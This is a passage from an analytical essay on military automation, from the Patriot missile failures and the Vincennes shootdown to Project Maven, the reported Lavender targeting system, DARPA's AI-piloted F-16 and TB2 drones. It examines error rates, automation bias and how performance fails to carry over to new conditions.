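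Early studies, in which Hawley took part, suggested that the logic was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it worked badly in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode. It recognised at first that a method suited to Safeguard might not suit Patriot. It changed its practice in 1991, when crews had to defend against ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for people to handle every step.

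### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery that was supposed to protect the nearby air base did not engage it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's computer.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how the system's computer confirmed that an object was a Scud. After the radar detected a likely missile, the computer predicted where it should be at the radar's next look and marked out an area there, called the range gate. The computer treated an object found inside the gate as a Scud and tracked it, and ignored everything outside. Because the prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time, an error in the clock moved the gate.

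The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To convert that count to seconds the computer had to multiply by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer could hold only 24 binary digits and dropped the rest. GAO gives the accumulated error after 100 hours as 0.3433 seconds. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the loss on each tenth was:

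0.3433 s ÷ 3,600,000 ≈ 0.000000095 s

An error that small does no harm over a few hours, but it grew for as long as the computer stayed on. GAO calculated how far it moved the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

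Once a battery had run for about 20 hours, the target fell outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second), which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The battery would have lost the missile at either speed.

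The same flaw would hardly have mattered in the war Patriot was designed for. Its designers expected it to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to stay at one site for only a few hours to avoid detection. After four hours, the clock error would have moved the gate by about 9 metres for a target at that speed. In Saudi Arabia the targets were two and a half times as fast, and the batteries mostly stayed in permanent positions. Successful engagements soon after a restart, however many, would not have shown how the system would perform after a hundred hours of running.

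Two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The error grows steadily and the system loses its target at a shift of 50%, so the limit was 20 hours (8 × 50 ÷ 20). According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to work this out. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed that other users ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time.

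Army officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long was too long. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck. Until then, crews could have cleared the error by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time.

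This was partly a failure to generalise. Israeli and American batteries shared the flaw, so the Israeli lesson applied to both. Officials set that lesson aside because of a belief about how American crews used the system, which they could have checked by asking the crews.

### What the Army concluded from 1991

Even if the battery had tracked the Scud, it might not have stopped it. The Army considered Patriot a success against the Scuds, but by April 1991 the *New York Times* was reporting that scientists doubted this. A year later Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, told a House committee that images of the engagements indicated a high miss rate. In September 1992 he and a colleague, Lewis, published a critique of the Army's study of Patriot's effectiveness.

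The shortage of data made the dispute hard to settle. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis used recorders, which is how they found the clock problem. The Scuds also tended to break up in flight, so observers could not easily tell whether an interceptor had destroyed the warhead or passed through falling debris.

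Government researchers have not agreed on how to describe the result. Hawley and his two co-authors wrote in 2005 of Patriot's "success" against the Iraqi missiles, but two years later Hawley called it a "seeming success", and in 2017 he declined to take a side. Kahn and colleagues still referred in 2024 to consistent success in Desert Storm, with more confidence than the record supports.

The success rate was also the wrong evidence for relying on the automatic mode, as the Army came to do after the war. By 2002 its guidance made automatic engagement the default. A perfect score against Scuds would have shown that Patriot could hit ballistic missiles, but the Army also needed to know whether it could avoid mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles. Patriot had shot down no friendly aircraft in 1991, though Hawley mentions several anecdotal reports of near misses in automatic mode. The Army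 then gave its operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people, which made them less able to catch the system's mistakes at a time when the Army was trusting it more.

### Iraq, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, counted nine that threatened defended areas over 30 days, and Patriot crews engaged all nine. The Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Over the same period, coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Patriot units shot down two of those aircraft, killing three crew members.

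The first was a British Tornado, two days into the war. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had less than ten seconds to decide. According to Brookings, which draws on the British inquiry, the Tornado's IFF signal also failed to reach the battery, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery, so they knew little about what else was in the sky.

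Commanders then tried to add a second check before each launch. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Hawley describes how this arrangement led to the second shooting. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where it had been sent, and its own radar picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

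In a different account, from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study quoted by Brookings, an operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it independently. The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, nobody had established that there was a missile.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were poorly suited to the 2003 Iraq war. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust its software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, crews instead faced a few missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft.

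The Army could have foreseen the problem. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators, reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully fix the fault, and the information never reached operator training. Testers assumed that crews would make up for the software's mistakes but never tested whether they could. Hawley also describes a Patriot culture that stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

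### One error rate in two kinds of war

Military writers call a mistaken attack on one's own side fratricide. Hawley's 2007 review puts Patriot's fratricide rate in Iraq at 18%, because two of the 11 engagements by US units were against friendly aircraft. Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, considered this unacceptable and asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate.

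Two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. That is far lower than the 18%, but both figures are correct. The 18% is the chance that a target was friendly when Patriot fired, and one in 20,500 is the chance that Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on any one flight.

Suppose that the rate per flight stays the same and the war changes. In an invented missile battle, the enemy fires 100 missiles and Patriot engages all of them, while friendly aircraft fly only 200 sorties. The expected number of friendly aircraft lost is:

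200 ÷ 20,500 ≈ 0.01

| | Friendly sorties | Missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft shot down | Share of engagements against friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Invented missile battle | 200 | 100 | about 0.01 (expected) | about 0.01% |

The second row has fewer friends and more enemies, but the system is no better at telling them apart. An army could fight about a hundred such battles, or run a hundred exercises modelled on them, before it expected to lose one aircraft to friendly fire. After that experience, trusting the software would seem sensible. In Iraq, however, there were 41,000 chances for the software to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

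The 18% can mislead critics in the same way. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine and everything else had stayed the same, the figure would have been about 2%. It describes one month in one war, so it can't be used as Patriot's general error rate.

The rate per flight is also rough because it rests on only two events. If such errors occur independently, a 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 170,000 flights to one in 5,700. Some flights passed many batteries and others passed none. After the second shooting, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire even in self-defence, so later flights faced little danger and the average understates the earlier risk. A real missile battle might also confuse the radar and the crew more than Iraq did, which would raise the error rate. The 0.01 therefore shows how the mix of targets changes the result, but it would be a poor forecast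 for an actual battle.

### How much of the blame belongs to automation?

The Defense Science Board called the missile defence in Iraq a substantial success and blamed much of the friendly fire on equipment outside Patriot's firing logic. Mode IV, the military's system for identifying friendly aircraft, had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships also could not reliably share and match their tracks. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own battalion.

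These failures would have been dangerous with any air defence system. In a third incident in the war, which did not involve Patriot's automation, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

However, automation made Patriot more dependent on equipment that was known to be weak. To question the computer, a crew needs other information, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none. A crew that has learned to trust the computer may not notice that this information is missing. The Board admitted that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, but it recommended better IFF, better links between systems and more control for the operators.

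In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army taught them to do. His laboratory's explanation starts much earlier, with designers who automated functions without working out what people would still have to do and whether they could do it.

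### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Navy had an even worse accident earlier with a similar system, Aegis. It had built its Aegis ships mainly to defend aircraft carriers against massed Soviet aircraft and missiles on the open ocean, where few approaching aircraft would be airliners. In July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, one of the first Aegis ships, the USS Vincennes, was in the Persian Gulf with civilian flights overhead. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

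According to Kahn and colleagues, who cite the Pentagon's formal investigation and a later analysis in the naval journal *Proceedings*, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew wrongly reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had attacked another American ship, the USS Stark.

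The Vincennes crew acted against correct information from their computer, and would not have shot down the airliner if they had trusted it. The Tornado was shot down for nearly the opposite reason, because the Patriot crew believed a computer that was wrong.

But correct software does not rule out faults elsewhere in the system. Kahn and colleagues note that Navy research on decisions under stress also pointed to the design of the Aegis display and to people's tendency to notice whatever fits what they already believe. If a frightened crew can report that an aircraft is descending when the display correctly shows it climbing, the designers also have a problem to solve.

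Patriot's developers could have learned from this accident. Hawley reviewed about 20 years of the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot and found no mention of the Vincennes or of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, although specialists had discussed both widely. The ship, the nuclear plant and the missile battery all depended on operators who had to understand a complicated automated system quickly when something unexpected happened, so that part of the lesson would have carried over despite their differences.

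### The Army and the Navy compared

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to show that automation bias depends on institutions as well as individuals. Both systems can leave identification and firing to people, recommend targets and wait for approval, or fire on their own while a person retains a veto, but the Army and Navy used them differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default and drilled its crews in set routines. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, even when the system could do it automatically, and taught them that the equipment might fail.

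The Navy's approach also had dangers. In a 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, R. Stephen Howard warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and advises getting friendly aircraft close enough to look. If time is short and no correct reply comes, he writes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The Navy was teaching this rule three years after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. The rule is reasonable for a fleet under attack in mid-ocean, but near a civilian air route, where an airliner cannot give the military reply, it could lead to another such shootdown.

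The comparison cannot establish which service was safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents in two different wars, and Kahn and colleagues do not say how many aircraft each system tracked without incident. It does show that buying the equipment does not ensure a safe level of human control. The two services had much the same options and made opposite choices, and each choice failed under conditions that exposed its weakness.

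### Hawley's lessons

After the 2003 shootings, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that his 1992 working paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But the paper was not published until 2005, when Hawley and his colleagues issued a version that discusses the 2003 war, so readers cannot tell from it exactly what he had foreseen. Hawley claims only that his field can predict the kinds of error that automation will cause, and says it is very weak at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be.

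His central lesson is that a supervised system can become unsupervised without a software change. If the crew is too poorly trained to challenge the computer, he argues, the system is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control. He doubts that even good training is enough, because the crew must stay constantly alert through long periods when nothing happens. General Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

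More reliable software doesn't remove this difficulty. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which failures did more harm when the automation was more reliable. Crews also get little practice at dealing with mistakes when they rarely see them.

Hawley therefore wants crews to learn through experience when to trust a system and when to check it. They would train on hard and confusing cases instead of routine drills. He would also involve skilled operators while engineers can still change the design, since the Pentagon usually leaves serious evaluation until a system is nearly finished.

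He does not want to abandon automation. People who insist on approving every shot may be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and he also regards too little trust as a danger. In 2017 he complained that promoters of newer automation, such as self-driving cars, dismissed experience with older systems because the technology had improved. He replied that the technology might be the easiest part to fix. His argument is persuasive for problems of attention and training, but less so for a particular fault such as the clock error, which a software update fixed.

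The Army acted on some of this. It accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In about 2006, it tested new software meant to correct the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in that test. Training for the test had gone badly, so the result reflects the crews' preparation as well as the software.

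A later Army manual, which Brookings describes, limits automatic fire by type of target. Crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but they usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This limits the lesson of 1991 to the kinds of target it came from. The rule still depends on correct classification. In 2003 the computer labelled one aircraft an anti-radiation missile and sent an interceptor after a ballistic missile that did not exist, and under the newer rule crews could still engage targets with either label automatically.

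## Image recognition, target lists and piloting software, 2017 to 2024

Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot used to tell a missile from an aircraft, and investigators could examine those rules after an accident. Image-recognition software, which the Pentagon began to deploy in 2017, derives its rules from labelled examples. These rules are huge sets of numbers that nobody can read as instructions, and they depend on which examples the developers had.

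### How a classifier learns

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each dot. A learned classifier multiplies and adds those numbers in many successive layers, using adjustable values known as weights, and ends with a score for each of its labels, such as "tank" or "truck". Many classifiers then convert the scores into percentages:

confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

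Suppose a program has only two labels, "tank" and "truck", and an image scores 4.0 for tank and 1.8 for truck. The gap is 2.2, and e^2.2 is about 9, so the program assigns odds of nine to one in favour of "tank" and reports 90% confidence.

Training sets the weights. People label thousands of images, and the program predicts a label for each one. It computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the confidence it gave to the correct label. Confidence of 90% in the correct label gives a penalty of 0.11, while 20% gives 1.61. The program works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the average penalty, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, says that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

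This procedure strengthens any pattern that separates the labels in the training images, even one that has little to do with tanks. If every tank in those images stands on sand in bright sun, the hard edge of its shadow may affect the result as much as its gun does. The shadow would be faint on snow under cloud. A new sensor changes the resolution and colours, a steeper viewing angle shows a vehicle's roof and hides its sides, and camouflage netting breaks up its outline. A person may still recognise the tank, but the pixel values differ from those used to fit the weights.

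The confidence figure may not reveal this. The formula divides 100% among the labels the program has, so it cannot show that an image resembles nothing in the training set. An image of a haystack also gets scores for "tank" and "truck", and if those scores differ by 2.2, the program will report 90% confidence.

### The Air Force's missile detector

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a failed test of an experimental program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program had learned from angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile, all from one sensor. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it rated its own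 accuracy at 90%.

A well-calibrated program is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. An officer who trusted this program's figure would have expected 10 mistakes in 100 detections and got about 75. Checking only the low-confidence detections would not have protected him, because the program's reported confidence was so high.

These figures come from an official's spoken summary of one experiment, and he did not say how many images it used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, which is more than the "subtle tweak" Defense One describes, and the result cannot show which change lowered the accuracy. It would be wrong to quote 25% as the accuracy of Air Force targeting software in general.

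Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. He was probably right about the accuracy, since more pictures from above might well have raised it. The false confidence is harder to blame on the data alone, because those pictures would not stop the program from giving its answers the same high confidence at the next unfamiliar angle. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whom Defense One cites, calls algorithms that fail under new conditions "brittle", the word that early studies had used for Patriot's automatic firing logic.

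More data is also harder to get in war than in commerce. A company that builds self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians from every side, but few people can photograph a Chinese or Russian missile launcher that way. Researchers therefore increasingly generate artificial images from real ones. These can supply missing angles, but they reproduce their makers' beliefs about how the launcher looks.

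### Project Maven

Project Maven began with a demonstration of a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. A colleague of Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, had paid a start-up $120,000 to train the model on unclassified drone video. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, approved the project in April 2017, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Work also wanted the armed forces to prepare for a possible war with China, but most of the data came from Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan, where the drones flew.

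The project had trouble getting good labels. Manson told The Wire China that it first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on the images. Commercial firms later did the work, with mixed results.

Special operations troops in Somalia received the first algorithms by the end of 2017, found them useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help they later got some value out of the software, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Kraus adds that Maven's detections were still wrong more than half the time, but Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an accuracy of about 80% a week after the combat trials began.

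Both figures could be true of the same software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it examines 1,000 patches of ground, of which 50 contain a vehicle:

| | Vehicle there | No vehicle there |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks a vehicle | 40 | 60 |
| Software marks nothing | 10 | 890 |

The software found 40 of the 50 vehicles, or 80%, but 60 of its 100 marks were wrong. It also got 930 of the 1,000 patches right, so its maker could advertise 93% accuracy. An analyst who must look at every mark cares most about the 60 false ones, while a convoy commander may care more about the 10 missed vehicles. An "accuracy" percentage is of little use unless readers know which of these it measures.

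The companies supplying Maven's software also changed. Google, one of the early suppliers, let its contract lapse in 2019 after its employees protested. Another company kept the algorithms running until Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended the work. By then Palantir, a data-analysis company, was building the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines detections with other intelligence. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting that year in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) presents the exercises as a successful example of soldiers and technology firms developing a system together.

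### From desert to jungle to snow

Maven's algorithms had become good enough in the desert by the time American forces tried them in the Philippines. There the objects were different and the background was mostly green, and Manson says accuracy fell to 30% or lower. The software also failed in Ukraine in early 2022, where detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. It could not recognise tanks or objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made it useless for judging the damage from a strike.

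The Americans then collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had their suppliers retrain the algorithms. In the podcast discussion *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes retraining overnight. She stressed to The Wire China that the recovery took time. The two descriptions are compatible, because a computer can retrain a model in a night, but somebody has to collect and label the images first. She presents the work as an emergency response to failure and mentions no regular schedule. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the military narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

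By May 2022 the corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, with 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus. Those numbers suggest that the retrained system was useful, but they don't show how many of the points the Americans sent were real targets.

The Maven team had learned little from its success in the desert about how its models would perform in the Philippines, and little from the Philippines about how they would perform in snow. Its more general experience of gathering images, labelling them and getting better models from its suppliers did help in Ukraine. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that a vehicle classifier can be improved in this way because operators can, at least in principle, verify an identification and retrain the model if it was wrong.

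The best-known figures for Maven come from tests with the 18th Airborne Corps that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Human analysts were right 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, gives these figures for objects in general, while the Kyiv Independent's *NYT* gives them for tanks and adds that Maven's dropped to 30% in snow. Manson's figure for Ukraine is lower, at "10 to 30 percent", but it describes the software before retraining and covers other problems besides snow.

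These figures describe the software as of 2024. In 2026 War on the Rocks still called them the most recent public test data, and said that the Pentagon had no independent way to measure whether the gap with human analysts had narrowed. Manson's later reporting describes the software's performance but gives no comparable score. From 2023 the military gathered many images of Chinese ships, and the software learned to recognise a Chinese destroyer. But accuracy at sea is still "not where anyone would want it to be", and on a boat with one camera, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

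Maven's 60% is hard to compare with the human analysts' 84%, partly because the project's staff had trouble establishing how well people did the job. They also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can search vast areas that no analyst would reach and leave people to check what it finds. At 84%, an analyst with time for 100 vehicles would identify 84 of them, while software that examined 10,000 at 60% would identify 6,000. The benefit depends on the number of false marks, which the published comparison omits, and on whether people really check the results. One officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

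In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reject average human performance as a safety standard. They argue that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do, so a system that matched the human average could still be unacceptably dangerous. That is a good reason not to approve Maven just because it reaches 84%. But commanders still have to choose between analysts, software and some mixture of the two, so they need to know how each performs under the same conditions.

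### Lavender and the sample of several hundred

While Maven detected objects, an Israeli system named Lavender reportedly scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. In *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. The investigation cites six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

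Lavender was at first an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, according to a passage of the article reproduced on the polling website iSideWith, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They found that it was 90% accurate in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, and the army then authorised its sweeping use. Sources said they were to treat its decisions essentially as orders. The resulting list contained up to 37,000 people, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male, according to an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024).

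The Israeli military denied this. It told the Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that its rules required analysts to examine targets independently. Neither the list nor the sample is public, so outsiders cannot determine which account is correct. The discussion below assumes that the +972 account is accurate.

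A sample of several hundred may look far too small for a list of 37,000, but the size is not the weakness. If the staff checked 300 people at random and found 90% correct, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

The true accuracy would then probably lie between about 87% and 93%. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the length of the list. Pollsters rely on the same fact when they question a thousand voters about a national election.

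So the check did support a conclusion about the list the staff sampled, under whatever definition of Hamas affiliation they applied, and that conclusion was alarming. If the same accuracy held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them would not have been affiliated with Hamas, or between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 allowing for the margin of error. The army could use the sample to estimate how many mistakes to expect, but whether to accept that many was a moral and legal decision.

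It also could not establish the accuracy of a different list. If officers later lowered the score at which a person counted as a militant, they would add less certain cases, and the error rate would probably rise. The war was also changing the data as people fled their homes and lost contact with one another. The army would have needed fresh random samples throughout the campaign to find out whether the 90% figure still held. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

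The result of the check also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A better photograph can show whether software identified a tank correctly, but a person's affiliation has to be inferred from intelligence. If the checkers relied on the same records as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. According to Longreads' extract, the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. Even someone affiliated with Hamas is not necessarily a lawful target.

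The most serious change was in how Lavender was used. While it was an auxiliary tool, staff had other grounds for accepting or rejecting a name, and a wrong suggestion might be dropped. After the authorisation, a wrong suggestion could lead directly to a strike. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one officer. A check that the target is male would catch the women the system had marked by mistake, but none of the wrongly marked men.

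The 90% figure also did not account for who else would die. Even a strike on a correctly identified militant could kill his children. According to Democracy Now!, another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the military could strike them at home at night, when their families were there.

Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale that engineers use to rate safety equipment. A success rate of 90% to 99% falls in the lowest of its four levels, and the highest level requires more than 99.99%. The scale measures how often a protective function works when it is needed, so it does not apply directly to a list of suspects, but it gives an idea of how other fields regard a system that fails one time in ten when lives depend on it.

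### From a simulator to an aircraft

In one case, involving piloting software, the developers did the work needed to extend a result to a new setting. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in the simulator and won all five rounds. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task many times and adjusts its weights to favour the actions that earned higher scores.

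The fights were highly simplified. Each involved two aircraft at close range, armed only with guns. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position and speed, which a pilot in combat has to estimate. The program also made head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid because they risk a collision. Winning 5–0 under these conditions was good evidence that a program could master the simulated duel, but only weak evidence of how it would perform in a real one.

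DARPA therefore moved to a real aircraft in stages. GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* describes the X-62A as a modified F-16 with people aboard who could take control. It first flew with the learned software in December 2022, against simulated opponents, and DARPA acknowledged some differences from the simulator's predictions. In September 2023 it flew against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and progressing to nose-to-nose passes. By then, according to DARPA, the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

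The general method carried over from the contest, but the team had to revise the software repeatedly to make it work in the air. An aircraft's movement follows well-understood equations, so after each flight engineers could compare the predicted path with the measured one and correct the simulator or the software. Maven's developers lacked this advantage, because no equations describe what an enemy's tanks will look like in the next war. The safety pilots also allowed the team to discover faults without losing the aircraft.

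DARPA said the safety pilots never had to switch off the software during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the record is short. Even if all 21 flights had needed no such intervention and the software had stayed the same throughout, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% per flight at the 95% confidence level. The team kept changing the software, so the final version had an even shorter record.

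The Air Force and DARPA called the test a success without saying which aircraft won, so the public cannot tell whether the software fought as well as the pilot. The weapons were simulated, and duels on a test range could not show how the software would cope with several opponents, with jamming and deception, or with nobody aboard to take over. The flights supported further testing, but a decision to send such an aircraft into combat alone would have needed much more evidence.

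### Searching for the next failure

The Pentagon already rated the maturity of new equipment by technology readiness level, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the scale misses the most important failures in learned software. A prototype that works in an operational environment can reach level 7. A classifier could reach that level in a desert exercise and still fail in the jungle, because the scale does not account for the data developers used to train it.

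Browne and Bailey propose that a system pass five further tests before deployment. Its behaviour should match its commanders' intentions and rules, and test results from varied and hostile conditions should justify confidence in it. Its data should represent the intended mission, and its users should know its limits. Someone should be responsible for monitoring it and controlling new versions after it enters service. The Maven algorithms sent to Ukraine would have failed the data test at once, and an early failure on paper would have done less harm than one in the first weeks of a war. Browne and Bailey admit that complete confidence is impossible and that thorough testing may take thousands of cases. Evaluators using their framework must also guess which conditions to test.

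When an image model makes mistakes, a person normally has to go through them by hand and look for what they have in common. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, are trying to automate part of that search. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), they tested a general image model on 289 pictures of military vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It classified 81% correctly in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third. A simple average of about 71% would not describe the model's accuracy on any of the three videos.

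Their method sorts the pictures by setting. A vision-language model, which learns from images together with text, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar numbers. The largest object tends to dominate these numbers, so the researchers bring out the surroundings by subtracting the average for each class of vehicle from every picture in that class. For a picture of a tank in snow, the remaining numbers should mostly reflect the snow. A program then groups the pictures, and another model describes in five words what each group has in common. If the classifier does badly on the group described as "snow", the evaluators know what to test next.

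The researchers first tried the method on 887 photographs of dogs, some with artificial faults such as snow, rain and blur, and it picked out faults of this kind. They had reason to check whether it also worked on military vehicles, since the tool is itself a learned model and these images were less familiar to it. It grouped the military images by surroundings, but the descriptions overlapped. Military images are scarcer in the training data of such models, and video from a single campaign shows fewer kinds of place. Alblas and colleagues conclude that the method may speed up human inspection but is not ready to replace it.

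A further limitation of the experiment with the Ukrainian videos was that the same model classified the vehicles and produced the numbers for sorting them. If the model cannot detect some feature of a picture, such as a thin layer of netting, it may misclassify the vehicle and also fail to group it with other vehicles under netting. Using a different model for the sorting would reduce that risk, although two models trained on similar pictures from the internet could still miss the same features. The method can sort only the pictures it receives, so evaluators who have no images of a particular climate or enemy vehicle still have to collect them.

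## Drones in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and what others concluded, 2020 to 2026

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone, became famous for its part in the victory. A ground crew pilots the TB2 by radio, watches through its camera and decides when to release its small guided bombs, so its later troubles in Ukraine had nothing to do with machine learning. They arose because conditions changed while the drone stayed much the same.

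### The Bayraktar TB2

The TB2 cruises at about 130 km/h, which makes it an easy target for a modern air defence that is ready for it. Most of Armenia's defences were old Soviet systems, and many could not detect or reach a small, high-flying drone. Azerbaijan also sent old, unpiloted An-2 biplanes over the front. Armenian batteries that fired at them gave away their positions, and drones and artillery then attacked the batteries. After that, TB2s could circle over tanks and trucks with little risk of being shot down.

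Azerbaijan published video of the strikes throughout the war, and many commentators concluded that tanks were obsolete and that cheap drones could defeat air defences. Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, later cited the war in Foreign Affairs as one of several in which new technology was transforming warfare. But governments at war publish their successful strikes and withhold their failures. Israeli-made attack drones, artillery and infantry also did much of the fighting. Armenian tanks were exposed because their air defence had failed, and ordinary bombers would have threatened them too.

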